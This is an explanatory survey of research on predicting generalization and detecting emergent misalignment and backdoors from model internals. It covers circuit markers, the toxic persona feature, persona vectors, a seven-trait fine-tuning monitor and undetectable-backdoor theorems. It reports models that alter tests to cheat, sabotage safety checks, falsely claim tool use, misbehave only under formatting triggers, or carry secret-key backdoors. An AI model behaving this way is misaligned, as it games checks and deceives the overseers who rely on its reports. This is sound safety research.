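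Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, each with two kinds of changed input. They scored the methods by AUROC on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for one kind of change per task. The third column uses the model's own confidence in the first words of its answer, and the fourth uses a linear probe trained on the last word of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be correct.

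| Change to the input | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 |
| Names in another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 |
| Factual questions in another language | 0.939 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 |
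| Reworded instructions | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten tests. Value probing did less well, and in some tests the model's own confidence was a better predictor. Results on familiar data can be misleading. On price questions in the usual format, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.955, higher than the 0.907 of counterfactual simulation, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627 when the format changed.

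The advantage of counterfactual simulation depends on how much researchers know about the task. It was large when the names were in another language, where the algorithm is well understood, and small for multiple-choice questions, which cover many subjects and have little in common except their format. For the price questions, the method also needed a way to read a yes or no from the model's text. A simpler version that used the probability of the first few words scored only 0.624.

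These experiments rank the answers of a single model and do not compare how well two models generalize. A developer could compare two models by averaging each one's scores over a set of new inputs, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. The comparison would require unlabeled inputs from the new setting and a separate search for the causal variables in each model. A score of 0.8 might also mean something different in each model.

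The two studies predict different things, which may also explain why they disagree about causes. Whether one answer is right depends on whether the model carried out the necessary steps for that input, so inspecting those steps helps predict it. Which rule a model has learned depends on its training, which can leave other traces that are just as informative. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because Huang and colleagues identified causes by transplanting a specific variable, which is more precise than flattening all of a model's attention.

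If researchers can reconstruct a model's whole mechanism, they can predict particular failures. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers trained on examples of recursive functions, which solve a problem by applying the same procedure to smaller and smaller parts of it. The models learned shortcuts instead of the recursive procedure, and the researchers reconstructed those shortcuts. For one function, the reconstruction correctly predicted 91% of the cases in which the model failed. A developer who had such a reconstruction for each of two models could work out where each would fail and choose between them. However, the functions and models in the study were far simpler than those in practical use.

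### Circuits as markers for larger models

Other researchers have tried to summarize a model's mechanism as a single number without working out what the mechanism does. They extract a circuit, the set of connections that matter most to the model's output, and measure one of its properties. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the consistency of a model's circuit across inputs can predict how well the model generalizes to longer or differently structured arithmetic and logic problems.

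Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, developed a marker of this kind for choosing between vision transformers. They estimate the importance of each connection by how much the network's output would change if the connection carried only its average value. They found that networks with high OOD accuracy tended to depend more on connections from deep layers, and networks with low OOD accuracy more on connections from shallow ones. Deep layers usually represent more abstract properties, such as an animal's shape, while shallow layers represent details such as texture. PaperNotes' *Inside-Out*, a summary of the paper, gives the marker as

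$$\mathrm{DDB} = \log\frac{\text{total importance of deep connections}}{\text{total importance of shallow connections}}$$

Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) is a marker that requires images from the new setting but not their labels. The version that performed best uses only the connections that lead directly to the output.

The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives rank correlations for 26 forecasts, each from one training source to one new source. The table shows the average Kendall correlation for each dataset, converted to approximate pairwise accuracy.

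| Dataset | Forecasts | Marker | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (new artistic style) | 12 | 87% | 86% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 2 | 83% | 74% |
| Terra Incognita (new camera site) | 12 | 82% | 76% |

Over all 26 forecasts, the marker ranked about 84% of pairs correctly and ID accuracy about 81%. The marker did better in 20 forecasts, ID accuracy did better in five, and they tied in one. Peng and colleagues report a larger average gain of 13.4% over existing methods. That figure also includes the share of variance that a straight line explains, which can improve without any change in the ranking. On PACS, for example, this share rose from 0.77 to 0.86, but the marker's percentage of correctly ranked pairs was less than half a point higher than ID accuracy's.

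The networks also varied widely in ID accuracy. Those trained from random weights averaged 48% on PACS, while those pretrained on a large image collection averaged 97%. A marker could rank many pairs of networks correctly just by separating poorly trained networks from well-trained ones, so the correlations don't show how well it would predict which of two networks with the same ID accuracy generalizes better.

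OOD labels also influenced the marker's design. Peng and colleagues noticed the contrast between deep and shallow layers by relating circuits to OOD performance on the same tasks they later used to evaluate the marker. They also had to choose where shallow layers end and deep ones begin, and in the supplement they identify the best boundary by how well the resulting marker correlates with OOD performance. For one version of the marker, the average Spearman correlation was 0.85 using the best boundary and 0.63 using the worst. Testing the marker on new datasets without changing the boundary would show how much of its success depends on these choices.

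The second measure, the Circuit Shift Score, is meant for use after deployment. It compares a network's circuit on familiar images with its circuit on new ones, assuming that a larger change means lower accuracy. It improved on existing methods by an average of 34.1%. Like the Dispersion Score in its original experiments, it predicts which new data a single network will be less accurate on, not which of two networks will do better.

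Extracting circuits is also slow. For a batch of 32 images, an ordinary run of the network took 123 milliseconds and extracting the circuit took 1,585, about 13 times as long. That delay is acceptable for choosing between two finished models but less so for constant monitoring.

### Comparing circuits across training sources

The circuit score of Banerjee and colleagues compares circuits across several known training sources instead of using images from the new setting. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one source and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and there are $c$ classes, the score is

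$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}$$

A network scores well if it recognizes painted and photographed dogs in the same way, but dogs and horses in different ways. If its average similarity is 0.9 within classes and 0.3 between them, its score is 0.6.

Across the 48 models trained on PACS, the circuit score had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the missing style, compared with 0.73 for ID accuracy. On two larger collections, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for the circuit score, and 0.68 and 0.62 for ID accuracy. With cartoons as the missing style, a developer who tested models in order of circuit score would have found the best ones within the first five, compared with the first seven in order of ID accuracy.

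These gains are larger than those of Peng and colleagues, but training method could explain part of them. Models trained in the ordinary way had low circuit scores and low OOD accuracy. Models trained with invariant risk minimization, which encourages a network to rely on cues that work equally well in every source, scored high on both. When Banerjee and colleagues compared models with the same training method, the correlation stayed above about 0.89, but those models still differed in architecture and regularization. Banerjee and colleagues kept random seeds fixed, so the experiment does not test whether the score can separate models that differ only in their seed.

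They also prove that the score becomes more reliable as the number of sources $M$ grows. For any two models, the probability that the estimated scores are in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

where $m$ is the true difference between their average scores and $\sigma^2$ is how much that difference varies between sources. But the right order here means the order that the scores would have with unlimited sources, not the order of the models' OOD accuracy. To connect the two, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher score, and they support this assumption with the same experiments. The proof therefore adds no independent reason to trust the forecast.

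One of their arguments for using circuits is that a good marker should distinguish models that compute the same function in different ways. This is true if the models agree only on the training sources. If they agree on every input, they have the same OOD accuracy, and a marker that ranks one above the other is responding to a difference that doesn't affect that accuracy.

The method depends heavily on having several sources. With only one, each circuit is compared with itself, so the similarity within classes is always perfect and only the separation between classes can vary. The correlation with OOD accuracy then fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. A developer whose cow photographs all came from similar pastures would have only one source, and so could not check whether the classifier recognizes cows the same way in different scenery.

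## Can internals flag a fine-tuned language model that passes its tests?

Internal measurements can sometimes reveal a problem in a fine-tuned language model even when the model scores zero on the standard test for that problem. The evidence comes from a few models that researchers deliberately trained badly. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The most thoroughly tested monitor for it is accurate, but its developers measured accuracy by agreement with behavioural tests. Their results therefore show that internals can substitute for those tests, but don't show whether internals can detect problems the tests miss.

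### How researchers score emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

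Most later studies follow the scoring method of Betley and colleagues. The model answers open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for, and a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that score below 50 for coherence are discarded, and the misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment.

Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter grader that counts only malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Expressing a wish for more power does not count. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

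### A feature that rises before the test score does

To find out what fine-tuning changes inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the model's middle layer. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether this caused misaligned answers. For the most promising features, they also subtracted the direction from the activations of misaligned models to see whether the misaligned answers stopped.

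The feature with the strongest effect, named the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Across the models examined, the change in its activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models. But the researchers had picked the feature partly because its activation rose in nine of those misaligned models, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

In a better experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad data in different proportions. The behavioural test first showed misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

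A developer comparing a model trained on clean data with one trained on 5% bad data would see the same score for both, and only the feature would distinguish them. That difference should change the developer's choice only if the second model behaves worse somewhere. The feature's rise could be a harmless trace of the bad data, but it would still be a useful warning against adding more.

### Do the 5% models misbehave?

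One experiment suggests that the toxic persona feature can indicate misbehaviour that the main misalignment test misses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. The resulting model and a comparison model trained on honest answers both scored 0% on the main test. But the feature was more active in the model trained on cheating, which also behaved worse on three other tests. It more often answered questions as if it had used tools it did not have, removed safety checks that got in the way of its task, and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

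Here the feature picked out the worse of two models with the same score, but it does not seem to explain all of the difference between them. Adding the feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model sabotage safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase its false claims about tools.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Models trained on 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their response as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked for this format. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

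This makes it more likely that Wang and colleagues' 5% models would misbehave in the right context, at least those trained on code. But the two studies used different harmless data (secure code in one, chat in the other), and Dubiński and colleagues did not measure internals. Measuring the toxic persona feature in their models, with and without the formatting, would show whether it rises in the models that misbehave only in context.

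An internal measurement could miss such models too if it uses only ordinary prompts. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on bad medical advice alone, always with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time with that instruction and at most 1% without it. Without this cue, the activations associated with the harmful behaviour may be absent as well. The rise Wang and colleagues found is encouraging in this respect, because they measured it on standard prompts without such a cue.

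Low activation of a known feature does not prove that a model is safe. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found 20 features that control emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B and penalized any change in them towards misalignment during fine-tuning. After one pass through a dataset of bad financial advice, the strongest penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, although it also made 12% of answers incoherent. Misalignment gradually returned with further training, and a new search at the same layer found other features that could also produce it. Ordinary fine-tuning does not penalize particular features, so the result mainly concerns developers who train a model against the same features they use to check it.

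### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues searched millions of features for one related to misalignment. Chen and colleagues (2025) instead started from a named trait, such as evil, and constructed a direction for it, called a persona vector. They compared a model's activations when a prompt told it to show the trait with its activations when a prompt told it to suppress the trait:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

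Each $\bar h$ is the average activation over many responses. After fine-tuning, the change in the model's average activation along $v$ indicates whether the model has moved towards the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors predict the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

This method assumes that a direction keeps its meaning when the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this. Vectors taken from early in OLMo-3-7B's training still steered the same traits in the finished chat model.

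Some traits are easier to measure this way than others. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a direction for impoliteness separated contemptuous answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. A direction for sycophancy scored only 0.57 when separating answers with clear pushback from answers with none, barely better than guessing.

### A monitor based on seven traits

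Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether several such directions work better than one. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 activation vectors for each side, all from the model before fine-tuning. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

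$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^-\rVert}$$

During fine-tuning, they saved a checkpoint every ten steps and ran 115 neutral prompts through it. If $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$ and $\bar h^{(0)}$ the average before fine-tuning, the drift along trait $t$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \bigl(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\bigr)\cdot d_t$$

The seven values form the drift vector, which is divided by the length of $\bar h^{(0)}$ so that models with large and small activations are comparable. For example, a negative value for harmlessness means the model's activations on neutral prompts have moved towards those it used to produce when told to ignore safety.

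The drift vector alone doesn't measure how misaligned a model is, so Nghiem and colleagues trained a regressor for each model to predict the misalignment rate from the vector. Their main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They call a checkpoint dangerous if its measured misalignment rate is above 6%, and the monitor flags checkpoints whose predicted rate is above 6%.

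The experiments used four models with seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The regressors were trained on runs from four datasets: insecure code, a mostly harmless set with some answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and school maths problems. The test consisted of 36 runs on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. These runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

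The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table compares it with regressors that used other information from the same checkpoints.

| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
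| Size of the weight changes in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector detected nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits, but it wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. With a random forest, it wrongly flagged only 8.4% of the safe checkpoints but missed 14.7% of the dangerous ones.

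The choice of traits also matters. The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as formality and humour, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone produced the same decisions on the test data as all seven original traits.

The choice of regressor matters almost as much. With the same seven traits, a linear regressor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. A developer could reasonably have chosen it because it performed about as well as the random forest on the calibration data, but it would have raised almost six times as many false alarms.

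### Two runs with equal drift

A single axis explains 78.6% of the variance in drift across the final checkpoints of the calibration runs. Moving along it mainly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. A model's position on this axis may not be enough to judge it.

Two fine-tuning runs of the Llama model both drifted about 0.49 along the main axis but gave misaligned answers at different rates. The model trained on insecure code gave them 4.0% of the time, and the model trained on subtly wrong advice gave them 29.2% of the time. The two runs drifted differently along the seven individual traits, and the regressor can use those differences.

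Harmless fine-tuning can also cause large drift. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt in a dataset of reckless sports stories, and trained each model separately on the two sets of stories. The safety-conscious stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in the Llama model, and 65% as much in the Qwen model. But after training on the safety-conscious stories, at most 0.5% of any model's answers were misaligned, compared with 7% to 26% after training on the reckless ones.

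Without further calibration, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, so it responds to something more specific than the amount of change. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. Qwen was only slightly above the 6% threshold.

### What did the monitor have to predict?

In the main test, the training data alone was enough to tell which finished models were dangerous, because all 24 runs on bad advice became dangerous and all 12 runs on number sequences stayed safe. The monitor's predictions for these 36 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with their measured misalignment rates, but much of that could come from the difference between the two groups. Each combination of model and dataset had only three random seeds, too few to show whether the monitor can rank models that differ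 only in their seed.

The training data alone does not show when each run becomes dangerous. A rule based on the dataset and the number of training steps might predict this fairly well, since misalignment generally grows during training, but Nghiem and colleagues did not include such a rule among their baselines.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it first fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. On average, it fired only 0.4 training steps early. All five false alarms came shortly before a run became dangerous, so they may have been early warnings, but five are too few to rely on.

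Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor to decide when to run behavioural tests. It takes less compute than those tests because it needs no generated answers and no second model to grade them. But every checkpoint they call dangerous had already failed a behavioural test. A model that is dangerous only in an untested context would count as safe in their data, and flagging it would count as an error.

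### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The monitor depends on labelled examples of dangerous fine-tuning. Both dangerous test datasets consist of bad advice, similar to the bad medical advice in the calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the medical advice from the calibration data and tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

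A broader version of this test excluded all the bad-advice datasets from calibration. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the reckless sports stories were added to the calibration data, and 68% when they weren't. The calibration data seems to need enough clearly misaligned runs, but these can be about different subjects from the new runs.

Changes to the model or training method can also require recalibration:

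| Change | Result without recalibration |
|---|---|
| Updating all the weights instead of a small added set | Missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints |
| Qwen with 14 billion parameters | Missed all of them |
| Phi-4, a different model with 14 billion parameters | Missed none, flagged 7.4% of safe ones |
| Starting from a model that was already misaligned | Never fired |

Calibrating the monitor on the larger Qwen model's own runs reduced missed checkpoints for that model to 16.4%. Recalibration did not solve the problem for models that started out misaligned. The monitor measures change from the original model, so it works best when that model is known to behave well.

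Longer training caused false alarms. In a run on 5,000 harmless examples, an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps to the alarm and calibrating it on another long harmless run reduced false alarms to 2.8% or less for every model, without missing any dangerous checkpoints in a long run on risky financial advice.

### Equal scores can hide different behaviour

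A monitor that predicts a single misalignment rate can't distinguish models that misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded questions from the same subject area as the training data. If $r_b$ is how often a model showed behaviour $b$ before fine-tuning and $r_b'$ how often it did afterwards, the shift is

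$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

A model that deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 68% afterwards has a shift of 0.2, because it has moved a fifth of the way from 60% to 100%.

The rate measured with the eight standard questions of Betley and colleagues captured the overall size of the change well. Its correlation with the average shift was 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models. But among the 1,317 pairs of models with exactly the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median of the largest difference within a pair was 0.28, four times what the choice of test questions would produce by chance. The behaviour that differed most was most often deception.

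In many of these pairs, both models probably scored zero, since about 50 of the 104 models would have to share one rate to produce so many matches. Fine-tuning on insecure code and on one set of wrong maths answers both gave a rate of zero on the standard questions, averaged over the eight models. But the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18, and the maths answers shifted deception by 0.31. A model can therefore score zero even when its behaviour has changed, as the cheating model of Wang and colleagues did.

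These figures are limited because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Deception was also common before fine-tuning, with rates of 46% to 70%, so a shift of 0.20 in deception is a rise of only 6 to 11 percentage points.

Nghiem and colleagues also trained their monitor on a single rate, based on 72 questions. Its decisions agreed with a separate 140-prompt safety test on 96.4% of checkpoints, which is some evidence that it isn't specific to those questions. However, that test also combines different behaviours into one score. Training a separate regressor for each of the eight EMERGE behaviours would show whether the drift vector can distinguish a more deceptive model from a more discriminatory one.

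### Models with deliberately implanted behaviour

Researchers also test internal methods on models with behaviour that they have implanted and know about in advance. Simple comparisons of activations can reveal a lot about these models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, some trained to believe false facts, some to hide a secret word, some to give harmful advice, and one to love cats. The method runs random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or word fragments):

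$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h^{\text{after}}_j(x) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\bigr]$$

This difference often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text is unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the researchers translated the difference into words that included "stocks" and "investments". A language model given this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the original and fine-tuned models.

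This method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning but no examples of the hidden behaviour. A linear probe would need labelled examples, including any cue that triggers the behaviour, which a developer searching for an unknown problem would not have. So if a probe trained on examples of implanted and normal behaviour separates the two, that doesn't show that a developer could have found the implanted behaviour without knowing about it.

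Implanted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect. The examples used to implant it usually share one theme, so the model can learn a constant shift towards that theme and apply it even to unrelated text. The researchers consider this a form of overfitting. When they mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the trace mostly disappeared, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. A flaw that arises naturally would probably come from a small part of a large, varied dataset, so its trace could be much fainter.

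Wang and colleagues call their own case fairly easy for similar reasons. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, it was easy to produce, and the fine-tuning was short. The toxic persona feature remained detectable when only 5% of the data was bad, but they had first identified it in badly misaligned models.

They also tried ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had risen most, so someone reading the list might have noticed it. But they had not found a way to confirm which of those features affect behaviour without knowing what behaviour to test for.

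## What can internals not settle, even in principle?

We can't be sure from activations on in-distribution data which of two models will do better off-distribution, because the two can have identical activations on every in-distribution input and still behave differently on other inputs. Inspecting the weights may reveal the difference, though in some special cases a dishonest developer can make it practically impossible to find.

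### A unit that stays silent

Suppose no photograph in a cow classifier's ID data shows a cow on sand. Add a unit to the last hidden layer that responds only to cows on sand:

$$u(x) = \max(0,\ s(x) - t)$$

Here $s(x)$ measures how much the photograph looks like a cow on sand, and the threshold $t$ is higher than $s(x)$ for every ID photograph. The unit's activation is therefore zero on all ID data. If $f(x)$ is the original score for "cow" and $c$ is the unit's outgoing weight, the new score is

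$$f_c(x) = f(x) + c\,u(x)$$

A version with $c = 5$ and a version with $c = -5$ both give the original score on ID photographs, with all the same activations. For a cow on a beach with $f(x) = -1$ and $u(x) = 1$, the first version gives a score of 4 and recognizes the cow, while the second gives −6 and misses it.

Any marker computed from ID activations has the same value for both versions, so it can predict which one generalizes better no better than chance. They have the same participation ratio and torsion, the CKA distance between them is zero, and a probe trained on one works equally well on the other. Ordinary training can also produce behaviour that appears only off-distribution, as in the one-layer bracket models that applied a discarded rule only to OOD strings.

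*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a related result for linear networks with one hidden layer. Among networks that reach the lowest possible error on the training data, those that also have the lowest error on a second dataset, which may be out of distribution, differ from the rest only in how they treat input directions absent from the training data. The hidden activations on the training data therefore give no information about error on the second dataset.

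### Why markers can work anyway

No marker based on in-distribution activations can work for every possible pair of models. If one works in practice, it's because training tends to produce some models and not others.

Gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the training error. A silent unit, which outputs zero on every training photograph, has no effect on that error, so gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Those weights could be left over from the random initialization or from earlier training on other data, though weight decay would gradually shrink them. This suggests that silent units are a greater risk in models pretrained on varied data and then fine-tuned on a narrow task, since some units may be active in pretraining but silent on the fine-tuning data.

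The argument doesn't apply to the weights, because the two versions have different values of $c$. A developer who found the unit and worked out what it detects could predict which version would miss cows on beaches. But a summary statistic of the weights might not be enough. Changing $c$ from 5 to −5 doesn't change the size of any weight. Flipping the sign of one column is a reflection, so the singular values of the weight matrix and its effective rank also stay the same.

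### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that even full access to a model's weights is sometimes not enough to tell whether it has been tampered with. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it slightly. They prove that, for some kinds of model, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model) can distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

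The theorem requires a malicious trainer who controls the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, both built on random features, with at most one hidden layer. A second theorem applies to any classifier, but only when testers can query the model and cannot see its weights.

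Ordinary training of deep networks has little in common with these conditions. It adjusts every layer, and an honest developer doesn't choose the random numbers to hide anything. Further training might also disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the backdoors from their second theorem can survive it, but leave open whether those undetectable from the weights can too.

The theorem also has little bearing on which of two models generalizes better. If a backdoored model did noticeably worse on a dataset that anyone could collect without the key, testing on that dataset would expose the backdoor. An undetectable backdoor therefore matters for security, but it shouldn't noticeably change accuracy on images from a new hospital or camera.

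In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that backdoors learned only from the labels of training data can't be hidden this well. An attacker can plant such a backdoor only if a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs should trigger it, so a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

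This gives only limited reassurance about flaws that a model picks up from its data. As with a linear probe for implanted behaviour, the defender needs labelled examples that a developer may not have. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the training inputs and the inputs used to test the backdoor come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a shortcut whose effects appear only off-distribution.

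### The same answers from different internals

Two models can also give the same answer to every input while their internals differ. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units whose activations each have a variance of 1, so its participation ratio is 2. Dividing the second unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 changes no output if the unit is linear, but it reduces that unit's variance to 0.01 and the participation ratio to about 1.02. A marker based on this ratio would rank one model above the other, although they have the same accuracy on any dataset.

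Braun and colleagues show that this freedom is large even in a nonlinear network. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Like the manipulation of CKA scores, this result shows that such activations are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

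There is less freedom if a network has to tolerate small random changes to its weights. Take the simplest two-layer network, $y = w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 w_2 = 1$. If the noise in both weights has the same small variance, the variance it causes in the output is proportional to

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

The sum of the squared weights is 2 if both weights are 1, and about 100 if they are 10 and 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks that best tolerate noise in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities between training inputs. Tolerating noise in the inputs does not guarantee this shared pattern, and neither does low error on a second dataset.

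Training methods that favour small weights may therefore make the internals of different networks more comparable. But tolerance to weight noise doesn't solve the problem of the silent unit, because it doesn't constrain the network in directions that the training data never use. In linear networks, minimizing the total size of the weights constrains those directions too.

### Organized and tangled networks

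Even when two models give the same answer to every input, their internals may affect what they learn next. In the two-weight network, a small step of gradient descent changes the product $w_1 w_2$ in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The product therefore changes about 50 times as much in one step when the weights are 10 and 0.1 as when both weights are 1.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that something similar matters in larger networks. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input.

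One of these networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but changing one in the trained network distorted the picture.

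Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of representation unified and factored, and the second fractured and entangled. They expect an entangled network to have more trouble learning new things, because a change that improves one part of its behaviour may damage others.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), who helped develop this prediction as co-authors of the earlier paper, tested it in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They repeatedly fine-tuned networks on one region of a picture, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and measured the damage to the rest. Over 30 rounds, the evolved networks were damaged less than the trained ones in all four tasks of this kind. In a fifth task, the networks had to learn an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, and all of them were badly damaged. A developer choosing a model to fine-tune would therefore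 need to know whether the planned change suits the model's internals.

The four tasks favoured the evolved networks, because Lehman and Stanley had created the new pictures by varying a weight in those networks. When they used two pictures from an image-editing model instead, the evolved skull network still did better in the end. But it took between 26 and 67 rounds to pull ahead on pixel error, and some other edited pictures worked less well.

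Training ordinary networks to imitate the evolved networks' internals reduced the damage in three of the four original tasks. This is better evidence that the organization of the internals matters, because the evolved networks' unusual architecture can't explain the improvement.

Evidence that this matters in large models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but it may have learned either a single mechanism or separate mechanisms that cover more cases.

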